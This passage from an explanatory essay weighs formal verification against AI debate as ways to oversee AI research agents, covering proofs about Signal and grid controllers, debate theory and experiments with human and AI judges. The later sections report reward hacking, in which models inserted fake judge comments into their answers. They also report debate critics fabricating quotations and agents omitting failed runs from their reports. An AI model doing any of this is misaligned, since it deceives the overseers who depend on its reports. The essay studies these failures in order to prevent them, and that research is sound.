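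They reply that Resolution can give something back. It intends to publish quickly and openly, share its research software where security allows, work with organisations that train new researchers, and use part of its grant to support good research elsewhere. Above all, it expects AI systems to do much of the work that would otherwise require more people.

The first part of this reply is reasonable but slow. By Irving's own forecast, someone who starts training in alignment today may have only two or three years to use that training. The second part depends on how well AI systems can do research that is hard to check. The Alignment Project's alternative was to recruit people already senior in economics, physics or statistics and teach them about alignment. Irving described the institute's approach as a bet on building up the field, and said Resolution was "pivoting more to the machines".

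The two strategies compete for some of the same people. The Alignment Project relies on the institute's alignment team to explain to newcomers, such as a professor of economics, which alignment problems matter, and that team has lost several members to Resolution. Irving says the institute finds it much easier to hire talented junior researchers than senior ones, so the departed members may be hard to replace. Part of Resolution's conditional $52 million depends on how successfully it hires, which gives it a financial reason to keep recruiting.

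## Whether safety can be written as a formal specification

A funder's division of money between proof and debate should depend partly on how many of the harms people fear from AI can be defined mathematically. Where engineers can specify those harms over an adequate world model, proof is better than argument, because a convincing argument may still be false. Somebody has to judge the AI's work for harms that engineers cannot specify, and debate could help that person.

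Mike Dodds works at Galois, a company that uses formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying computer systems). In *Specifications Don't Exist* (Galois, 2025), he imagines aliens who will spare humanity in return for a verified compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Verifying a compiler would cost a fortune, but people know how to do it. If the aliens ask for a verified web browser, humanity is lost, because nobody can say precisely what a browser is supposed to do. Dodds thinks a useful specification is mathematically clean, easy to reason about, widely agreed and stable when the system changes, and that it describes behaviour at a clear boundary between the system and everything else. He thinks few systems allow such a specification.

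A cryptographic library meets Dodds's conditions well, a grid controller meets some of them, and an AI's written research advice meets hardly any.

### A cryptographic library

Messaging apps and banks rely on cryptographic libraries, which are ready-made code for encrypting and decrypting data. An obvious requirement is that decryption D undoes encryption E, for every key k and every message m:

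D(k, E(k, m)) = m.

But a library that never encrypts anything also meets this requirement, since E can simply return m. The specification therefore has to cover secrecy as well. Suppose an attacker chooses two messages, the library encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker guesses which. For every attacker with a realistic amount of computing power, the specification could require

P(correct guess) ≤ ½ + ε,

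where ε is negligibly small. Engineers would also want memory safety, meaning that the program never reads or writes outside the memory it is supposed to use. OpenSSL, a very widely used library, lacked one such check until 2014, and attackers could exploit the gap (known as Heartbleed) to copy secret keys without leaving a trace.

AI can now prove properties like these for software in everyday use. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents proved key security properties of the compiled code behind the messaging app Signal. One of these is forward secrecy, which stops someone who steals current keys from reading earlier messages. An agent wrote the specification with guidance from people, who approved it. Other agents then produced about 6.5 million lines of proof without supervision, and the proof checker Lean checked them against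 that specification.

*Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the proofs concern a small test program that uses Signal's library for one-to-one conversations. They leave out group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side channels, according to VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*. A side channel is an accidental leak, such as the time a program takes to respond. Suppose code compares a guess with a 16-byte secret one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch. An attacker who can measure the delay learns when the first byte is right, then the second, and needs at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of up to 2¹²⁸. The code always gives the correct answer, so a specification that covers only its answers would not rule out the attack.

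Debate could help people decide what to prove, though it could add nothing to the proofs themselves. If a specification lacked a clause about timing, a critic that noticed the omission could demonstrate an attack that exploits it, and the judge would only have to see the attack work.

A less ambitious specification can apply to far more software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, namely that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that these properties hold for 239 chosen entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes and on a modelled computer.

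A library that accepted every forged signature could satisfy all of this, because accepting a forgery does not crash anything. This is a logic bug, a mistake that breaks an implicit rule about how the software should work. Automated tools rarely catch such bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find them, of which the simplest worked best. To find these bugs, an AI has to infer what the programmers meant, which is closer to a critic's job than to a proof checker's.

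### Verified software under attack

DARPA tested whether proofs of this kind stop real attackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the agency's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots.

Professional attackers first had six weeks' access to the original vehicles, their documents and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

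The engineers then had three phases of 18 months each. In the first, they gave the quadcopter about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the code was memory-safe, that it dropped every malformed or unauthenticated message, and that any valid message it received would eventually affect the motors. The attackers had another six weeks, again with all the source code, and could not break in remotely.

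For the second phase, the engineers installed the verified operating-system core seL4 and used it to divide the vehicle's mission computer in two. One part ran the critical software. The other ran Linux and an unverified program for processing camera images, since in practice few designers can replace all of a vehicle's software. This time the engineers gave the attackers full control of the Linux part from the start. During a flight, the attackers destroyed the camera program but could not leave their part of the computer or disturb the flight. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling with the new code.

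In the last phase the engineers added a verified geofence, which overrides any behaviour that would take the helicopter out of a set area. Neither malware from a disloyal mechanic nor a preinfected camera could make the helicopter leave that area.

The attackers had succeeded against every vehicle before the engineers rebuilt the software, then failed for six weeks afterwards. This is good evidence that proofs about code can protect it from capable attackers, although another attack might still succeed and DARPA assumed that the hardware was correct.

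The camera program is the closest thing in these tests to an untrusted AI. The engineers proved that it could not interfere with the flight software, without specifying how it should otherwise behave. An AI company could confine a research agent in the same way. But the flight software did not depend on the camera program. If the helicopter had relied on it to report obstacles, the attackers could have made it report clear air without breaking the isolation. Isolation protects people much less from an AI adviser, because they use it in order to act on what it tells them.

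The proofs also took much more work than the code. SeL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and needed 480,000 lines of proof. Designing and writing it took two person-years, and proving it correct took another 11, besides nine spent on better tools. CompCert, a verified compiler, took only three person-years. Fisher and colleagues suggest this is partly because it is easier to define what a compiler should do, which is to produce machine code that behaves the same way as the source code. They could not find a concise way to define a correct operating-system core.

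Engineers were advised to write new code and its proof together, because verifying existing code was harder, and to verify only the parts on which the whole system's security depends. AI has weakened the case for writing code and proof together, since DeepMind's agents worked on Signal's existing code. Verifying only the critical parts still makes sense, because every additional part needs its own specification.

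### The grid controller

Power engineers can specify a controller for the electricity grid by limiting the probability that the frequency leaves its safe band within a given period. Yet a controller could meet that limit by cutting off the same district every time power ran short, leaving several thousand people without electricity. The engineers could respond with a limit on disconnections, then a rule for sharing them out, then an exemption for homes with medical equipment. Each rule is easy to formalise once somebody has thought of it, but it is hard to know when the list is complete.

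Debate could help here before anyone starts on a proof. One AI would propose a specification, and the other would earn a reward for describing a controller that satisfied it but no engineer would accept. An engineer who would never have thought of the neglected district can see the problem at once when it is described. The engineers would then add a clause, and the controller would need a new proof. If the critic found nothing, that would be weaker evidence, because the critic might have missed a gap or withheld one.

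Even a complete specification would be only as good as the world model behind it. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. For example, engineers used formal verification to show that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

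Dickson accepts that models can produce estimates, but thinks supporters of guaranteed-safe AI are promising "failure rates of 0%". In fact, Dalrymple and colleagues ask only for an upper limit on the probability of harm, and this limit rises as the model becomes less certain. The limit doesn't require perfect accuracy, but it may be too high to accept for a poorly understood system.

Some biological systems are still far from having useful models. Dickson considers a machine that makes DNA to order, with a proof that its products are harmless. Predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years, but in 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Measurements are also lacking. A map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of a whole brain at the same detail would need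 about a million times that. Another critic says in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that the proposal was to answer narrower questions, such as whether a machine can make certain known pathogens, and that nobody had proposed to simulate bodies. Engineers could specify this without a model of human biology by requiring the machine to reject any order that contains a sequence from a list. The machine would still make a dangerous virus that was not on the list. Engineers could instead let it make only sequences that biologists already know to be harmless, which would block the unlisted virus but also a great deal of medical research. Narrower specifications therefore make proof possible, but they either miss some harms or forbid some useful work.

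This trade looks acceptable for the grid, because engineers understand the physics and measure the system constantly, and a controller that is too cautious mostly wastes money. Harms that depend on human behaviour are harder to specify. Steve Omohundro, who has argued alongside Max Tegmark for provably safe AI, gives the example of somebody taking control of many self-driving cars and blocking the roads for extortion. A specification about collisions would miss this, because no car has to hit anything. He concludes that manufacturers should model physical and social dangers at several levels and supply a certificate that covers all of them. This may be the right aim, but it requires the models of social behaviour that Dickson thinks nobody can build.

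The two also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but thought it would greatly help the whole approach only once it reached superintelligence, if at all, because modelling and specification are harder. Omohundro expected that powerful AI for proving theorems, translating ideas into formal language and producing verified software would soon be widely available. The Signal proofs support Omohundro on software. On physical systems, however, Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* still described verification in engineering and biotechnology as lagging in August 2026. ARIA's second thesis includes the question of how to widen the range of systems that people can model and specify, but the agency gave up one chance to answer it by cancelling the next phase of its work on physical systems.

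Dickson's last objection is that a proof does not show that it describes the actual machine. A manufacturer might have used a different part or hidden a back door. For software, verifying the compiled code, as DeepMind did, removes some of this doubt. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats the match between the verified model and the real system as one of the main things to check in any formal evidence. Dickson thinks inspectors would have to keep checking physical equipment. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI already want temporary approvals and constant monitoring, so they can accept this burden. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, also supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems, on the basis of a proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning to AI.

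### Who checks the specification?

Once a program has been proved correct, any remaining faults are in what the proof assumed. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr reported that his team had found 325 bugs in C compilers by feeding them random programs. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a proof, but these were in a part that nobody had verified yet and in the model of the hardware. In six years of processor time, the team found no case of the verified part producing wrong code, and CompCert was the only compiler they tested with that record.

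Supporters think this is how verification should work, because the proof eliminated bugs where it applied and showed people where to look for the others. Critics can reply that for many AI systems the unverified assumptions would be the hard part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make a similar point about software in *The proof is in the spec*. They work for a company that sells verification and welcome AI's help with proofs, but they think the main difficulty has now moved to writing specifications, modelling systems and choosing the right assumptions.

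The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the processor works, which people have to trust. That is 1/250 the length of the proof, but more than twice the length of seL4's entire code. The description of the processor can be reused for other programs, so the next project should need fewer new lines.

Some researchers use the term "intent formalisation" for turning what people want into a specification that a machine can check. If an AI does this work, it can produce something that looks right and means very little. Suppose it writes, for the grid:

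"If all frequency sensors agree exactly, the frequency is within its safe band."

In logic, a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Real sensors nearly always differ by some tiny amount, so almost any controller satisfies this specification, including one that causes blackouts. Engineers therefore could not conclude from a valid proof that the controller is safe.

Several checks can catch such mistakes. A tool can measure how often the condition is true in recorded data. Programmers can put a known fault into the controller and see whether it still passes. An AI critic can look for an absurd controller that meets the specification, as in the search for the neglected district. These checks work well when people agree on what they want and the AI has merely expressed it badly.

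Dodds points out that most systems have too many informal specifications rather than none: manuals, design documents, slides, users' wishes and the existing behaviour people are used to. These often conflict, and when the manual contradicts what users rely on, somebody has to choose. Mathematics can expose the contradiction but cannot resolve it. A debate in front of the people responsible might help them choose.

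Supporters of proof can reply that once people find and correct a mistake in a specification, it stays corrected in every later version, whereas a debate judge has to decide again for every new answer. This makes proof attractive for a grid controller that will run for years, but much less so for a report that people will read once.

### Written research advice

An AI company asks its research agent which of two methods it should use to detect deception in its next model. The agent runs experiments and recommends method B. A program can formally check much of the agent's report. It can confirm that every figure matches the experiment's records, that the statistics follow from the figures, and that any theorem has a valid proof.

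The report could pass all these checks and still give bad advice. The agent may have chosen test cases that happen to suit method B, or left out a failed run. The company could forbid false statements, but as Dickson notes, true statements can mislead out of context. A full specification would have to state that the advice does not lead its readers to a harmful decision. Its world model would have to include the readers, what they already believe and how the next AI model will behave. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly argues that researchers have a fairly clear idea of what safety means for robots and control systems, but that its meaning for chatbots and medical recommendations, where it matters as much, is less well defined and depends on the context.

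Debate suits this task better. A critic can point out that the seventh run contradicts the recommendation and that the agent left it out, and the judge can check the records. Nobody needs to have listed in advance every way of misleading a reader. But the verdict now depends on the critic finding the omission and the judge understanding why it matters, and judges make mistakes.

Some researchers think formal methods can still be useful for such systems. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), presented at PLDI, a leading programming languages conference, describes ways to certify chatbots against what the abstract calls "catastrophic conversational risks", with stronger guarantees for new cases than ordinary testing gives. *Formal Methods are the Principled Foundation of Safe AI*, a 2025 position paper, also defends proofs about trained models themselves. The company could learn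 from such certificates how often its agent produces something recognisably dangerous. But someone must still define "dangerous", and the definition would probably not cover a polite, well-written recommendation of the wrong method.

Max Tegmark describes another approach in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. His team trained a neural network to add numbers, automatically extracted the method it had learned as a short program, and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those that weren't in the training data. People can then use the program without having to trust the network. He calls this a toy example. The specification was easy to write because everyone knows what addition is, but nobody has a comparable definition of good advice.

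Models that prove their own answers are an intermediate case. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed them in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). They train a model to give an answer and then convince a verifier, a simple program, that the answer is right. One of their examples is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. Suppose the model gives 21 as the answer for 1,071 and 462. It also supplies two numbers, −3 and 7, such that

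1,071 × (−3) + 462 × 7 = 21.

The verifier confirms that the sum equals 21 and checks that 21 divides both 1,071 and 462. Any number that divides both must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 21, so no common divisor can be larger. A model that gave a wrong answer could not find numbers that pass both checks.

A user can infer little about a particular answer from a model's high average accuracy. With this method the model may fail to prove some of its answers, but the user can rely on every answer that the verifier accepts. Nobody has to model the world or understand the network. The verifier can query the model over several rounds, so the exchange resembles a debate with one debater. In theory this is just as powerful as debate, because a fast verifier that sends random queries to a single prover can decide every problem in PSPACE, the same class that Irving and colleagues obtained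 for debate.

However, the verifier must contain an exact definition of a correct answer. A research agent of this kind could prove that its calculations and parts of its code are correct, which would leave the judge fewer things to check, but it could not prove that it had run the right experiment. Debate is less demanding here because a human judge can recognise a bad experiment without defining one.

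### Where specialists see a use for proof

Geoffrey Irving has also looked into formal methods. He, Gopal Sarma, Rachel Steratore and Sunny Bhatt surveyed experts in the field for *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), which examines whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. The study covers the software around AI models, where specifications are easiest to write, so it is more relevant to containing a research agent than to the quality of the agent's advice.

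One of ARIA's cybersecurity grants supports work of this kind. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the project, Keystone, which includes researchers from Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland. They are building verified software for the computers on which language models answer customers' questions. Several customers' questions may share one processor, and a fault could expose one customer's data to another. The requirement that no customer can read another's data is clearly defined, and almost everyone agrees with it.

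Two wider surveys give mixed results. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), small groups of experts scored possible projects for importance on a scale from −10 to 100. Provable ways to stop an unaligned AI from taking specific actions, such as copying itself out of a data centre, scored 35.2 and made the top ten. For *Expert Survey* (2025), a different group of specialists rated research areas. The four promising areas it discusses in detail include oversight and monitoring of AI agents but not formal verification. These results are compatible because the first concerns particular actions that engineers can define, while the second covers AI reliability in general.

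### Results that would settle the question

ARIA's cybersecurity projects should produce the earliest evidence. Each time its attackers break into a verified component, the teams could record whether the proof's assumptions were false or the specification was incomplete. If omissions from the specifications become rare after a few rounds, people can learn to write complete specifications for networked software. If attackers keep finding new omissions at the same rate, incomplete specifications are a serious limit even for code.

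Suppose engineers want to confirm that a power station failure has at most a 0.2% chance of pushing the grid's frequency out of its band. To be 95% confident from counting failures alone, they would need about 1,500 without a breach, which would take 15 years at 100 a year. They can test the world model much sooner by checking each second whether the change in frequency is among the outcomes the model allows, which gives over 31 million comparisons a year. Normal operation would rarely include the emergencies that matter most, so the engineers would also have to cause some deliberately on a small, isolated network. If the model passed and its limit on the chance of a breach was still low enough to be useful, Dickson's objection would fail for grids.

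For research advice, the two approaches should be tested against each other. One team would write a specification for honest reports, and another would then write a mix of sound and misleading reports, using tricks the first team had not seen. The organisers would count how many misleading reports the specification rejected and how many a judge rejected after hearing a debate, with both wrongly rejecting the same share of sound reports. If the specification did as well as the judge, and continued to as stronger AI systems invented new tricks, there would be little reason to fund debate for this kind of work. If it kept missing tricks that the judge could recognise, the company would need the judge.

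## Whether honest argument wins before a weaker judge

A company that depends on a judge to reject misleading advice needs honesty to be the winning strategy in debate, and it needs training to find that strategy. A model that learns some other way to win will be persuasive without being honest. The theory of debate has advanced since 2025, and Google DeepMind has trained a capable model using debate. But nobody has yet shown that honesty wins on questions whose answers people cannot check.

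### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Experiments with human debaters at OpenAI revealed the best-known problem with debate. Beth Barnes had one person argue for the right answer to a physics problem and another for a wrong answer, before a judge who did not know which was which. *Debate update* (2020), by Barnes and Christiano, describes several dishonest tactics that the team found and countered. In one, a debater said something ambiguous and later chose whichever meaning suited their case. With AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement and let the opponent question that copy, which does not know how the argument continued.

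The team had no remedy for obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater builds one by picking a relevant sub-claim that would support its answer and has about an even chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. It then supports that sub-claim with another chosen the same way, and so on. After many rounds, it either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. The debater does not know which assumptions are false, so questioning it will not reveal them.

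Suppose an AI's case for using a particular safety test has 1,000 steps, the conclusion needs all of them, and one is false. If neither debater can locate the flaw, the critic can only point at random, and a judge who checks one step has a 0.1% chance of finding it. Checking 100 different steps raises the chance to 10%, and the judge would have to check 500 for an even chance. An honest argument of the same length would look almost identical to the judge, because the critic would still insist that there is a flaw somewhere and every step the judge checked would be sound.

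In the prime-counting debate described earlier, the critic always knew which half of the range contained the false count. Barnes and Christiano give an example where it would not know. A quick test shows that a certain 617-digit number has prime factors, but nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but cannot say which without learning something about the factors, and a widely used encryption system relies on that being too hard.

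Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust a long argument only if a random search would find even a single flaw, or if the argument would fail only when many of its steps were false. For example, if a 1,000-step argument failed only when at least 100 steps were false, 22 random checks would have a 90% chance of finding a false one. But they believed that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments short enough or robust enough to meet either condition.

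### Replacing the critic with an estimator

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed rules under which nobody has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, makes the argument. The other, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. In slightly simplified form, a debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
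2. The prover says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another. A program works out what these imply for the original claim. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover named, the prover gains the difference and the estimator loses it.
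4. The prover chooses the sub-claim whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and the debate returns to step 2 with that sub-claim.
5. In the last round, a person judges one small claim, and the verdict replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose it is true that three undersea power cables will all be working in January, but the estimator gives this claim a probability of 50%. The prover says this is too low and makes a separate sub-claim about each cable. If the estimator now gives each cable an independent 90% chance, that implies a 73% chance for all three, and the prover gains 0.23. To stay consistent with 50%, the estimator has to give each cable about 79%. The prover then picks one cable, the judge reads the repair notice and finds that the cable will be working, and the prover gains 0.21. A dishonest estimator can avoid contradicting itself only until the debate reaches a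 fact someone can check. The rewards grow each round, so this last gain outweighs anything an honest prover lost earlier.

The false 1,000-step argument is arranged as ten parts, each with ten sections of ten steps. The estimator rates the conclusion as false but cannot locate the flaw. It therefore treats exactly one of the ten parts as wrong, which gives each part a 90% chance of being right. It gives each section of whichever part the prover chooses a 99% chance, and each individual step 99.9%. These figures are all consistent. If the prover bets that the last step is likelier than 99.9% to be true, it gains 0.001 in 999 debates out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other. On average it gains nothing, so it no longer benefits from obfuscation.

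But an honest prover with a sound 1,000-step argument does hardly any better. A dishonest estimator can give the same probabilities, and the honest prover then gains only 0.001 per debate at the last step. The rules therefore reward only stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong.

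For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to reverse the majority. If each has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the expected number of wrong studies is at most 66ε, so the probability of 17 or more is at most 66ε/17, or about 4ε, which gives the argument a ρ of about 4. With ε at 2%, the conclusion has at most an 8% chance of being wrong, even if the studies share data and tend to fail together. If only 50 of the 99 studies supported the drug, a single error would reverse the result, so ρ would be 50 and the same ε would give a bound of 100%, which is no guarantee.

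### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two limits on the prover's winnings. Suppose that the debate lasts d rounds, the argument is ρ-stable, and the prover can answer every sub-claim that might come up. An honest prover then earns at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

on average, whatever the estimator does. And for every prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that holds its average winnings to at most

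p/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where p is the proportion of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a small margin. A prover that answers fewer questions correctly can therefore expect to earn less. It follows that at an equilibrium where the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator adapts to it, the prover gives the right answer to more than 1 − 5ε of the questions. Here ε is a tolerance that the developer chooses.

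This guarantee holds only if stability and the prover's ability to answer sub-claims each fail on at most ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the questions. With ρ = 4, d = 5 rounds and ε = 1%, the theorem guarantees at least 95% correct answers, but each assumption may fail on only about one question in 410,000. No one has measured how often real research questions meet either assumption.

The theorem also doesn't show that a developer could find a suitable estimator through training. It shows only that one exists, because the proof constructs it by a procedure that would need to know the true answers. The estimator may also need much more computing power than the prover, since each extra sub-claim per round multiplies the bound on the estimator's size by about eight. The original version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability badly. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the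 mistake, and joined the paper as authors in the July 2026 version.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), published three months later, gives simpler rules for the same class of problems. The opponent either defeats an argument by showing that it is too sensitive to small errors, or chooses one sub-claim at random to examine further. With the right probabilities for that choice, the opponent has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim in each round. In the drug example, the opponent would pick one of the 66 favourable studies, and at least 17 of them (26%) would be false if the majority was really the other way.

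Over d rounds, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that minimum is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,000 debates would catch a liar at least once 95% of the time. Honesty is also the best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other side does. The 2025 rules guaranteed this only on average, and only if the estimator adapted to the prover.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do substantially better if they use human judgement only as a source of yes-or-no answers, as all previous theory had. For the 1,000-step argument, ρ is 10 and there are three rounds, which gives a chance of 1 in 1,000, the same as the judge had by checking a step at random. If the best argument for a conclusion is a long series of steps that all matter, cleverer rules of this kind will not make it easy to check.

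Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a way around this that would bring debate closer to ARIA's programme. Mathematical arguments depend on every step, while scientific conclusions often rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence. Debaters could therefore be required to prove their mathematical sub-claims in Lean and debate only the rest. This would help with a research report whose statistics are long but formal, but not with one where the long chain of argument is itself a matter of judgement.

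### Judges who make mistakes

These theorems assume that the human judges the last claim correctly, so they do not cover the systematic errors that worried Buhl and colleagues. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) uses the earlier assumption that people are wrong about a small, unknown share ε of questions. It describes a debate that the first debater can win only with an argument that would still hold despite that many errors. The case based on 66 favourable studies would still hold after a few mistaken verdicts, but a single one would break the 1,000-step chain.

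In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε, since many important questions have no known answers to compare with people's verdicts. Researchers could measure it on questions whose answers become known later, but people may make different mistakes on the questions that stay open.

Some biases are strong enough to affect who wins a debate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) analyses 196 written responses from judges of debates in which one side used a biased argument. The judges sided with the debater who used the biased argument in 121 responses (62%). Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, although there were few such judges in each category.

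One possible defence is to use several judges, though this helps correct a bias only if they do not all share it. If seven people each have an independent 60% chance of being right, a majority will be right 71% of the time. But on a question where a shared bias reduces each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only 29% of the time.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both single judges and juries. The researchers recruited 507 people and asked them about ten unfamiliar subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged the groups so that roughly half the judges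 began with a false belief about the subject.

Individual judges improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6% after a debate, while people who instead questioned a single AI arguing for one of the answers went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The comparison favours debate, but less than it appears to, because judges who ignored the debate and tossed a coin between the two answers would have improved from 41.3% to about 50%. The judges' percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than chance.

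Juries did better, and with a weighted vote accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. People who were very confident after the debate were also more often right. This is relevant to whether training should give more weight to confident judges, which UK AISI has asked outside researchers to study. Deliberation had a worrying effect in panels of similar judges, where a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong one, even when those who were right had started out more confident. The opposite happened in diverse panels.

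### AI judges

AI systems would have to judge most of the debates in a training run, so their accuracy matters too. Early results depended on whether the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In experiments published by Akbir Khan and co-authors in 2024, the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Later that year, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with direct answers from the judge on a wider range of tasks. When the debaters had no private text, debate did not consistently help.

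Two years later, the results are still mixed. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Larger AI juries did not do significantly better than smaller ones.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal offer a possible explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). They found that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A stronger model that writes better answers may not have this advantage. They also summarise a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability between overseer and AI. In all four games, success became less likely as the AI got stronger.

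All these experiments measure whether a debate helps someone choose between answers. That is useful if people hold debates while using a system, as Buhl and colleagues propose. But the main purpose of debate is to train a model whose answers people can believe, and a judge can become more accurate without the model becoming any more honest. For example, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training the debaters raised judges' accuracy by four percentage points, but the debaters had to argue whichever side they were given, so they spent half of their training defending false answers.

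### What debate training does to a model

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, provides the best evidence so far on the model itself. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its solutions without seeing the right answers. In one version, the model only had to convince the judge. In the other, it also played a critic who attacked each solution and was rewarded with the share of the judge's votes that the solver did not get. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

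Without a critic, the model learned to cheat by inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions. About 90% of solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's scores rose while the model's accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy reached its peak more slowly but stayed there.

The peak was also a little higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. A model trained on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. The lack of a later decline probably matters more than the two extra points, because developers who do not know the right answers cannot tell when to stop training.

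This is good evidence that debate can make a model's answers more accurate, at least in mathematics. It is less clear whether debate makes the model honest. When the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction and the solver went back to giving correct ones. But training also overrode the critic's instruction to confirm correct solutions. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did.

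With a weaker judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. One network played both roles, and the same training taught it to solve problems correctly as the solver and to bluff as the critic, because the judge rewarded both. Letting the solver reply improved the verdicts, but the solver then began to write in capital letters and make accusations too.

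Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long answers, which the judge was biased towards. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In another experiment, they rewarded the critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. It improved slowly, even though a critic trained only to classify solutions did so accurately. A debater can therefore identify the correct verdict and still struggle to convince a weaker judge, which is a direct problem for the idea that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

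*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. If models' beliefs are mostly true, this advantage would favour honest debaters. However, the study did not measure whether judges became more accurate, and an advantage in untrained debaters might disappear once training rewards them for winning.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated the effect of training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring those that did best with a judge. On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic corrected this. Choosing the strongest critiques made no measurable difference.

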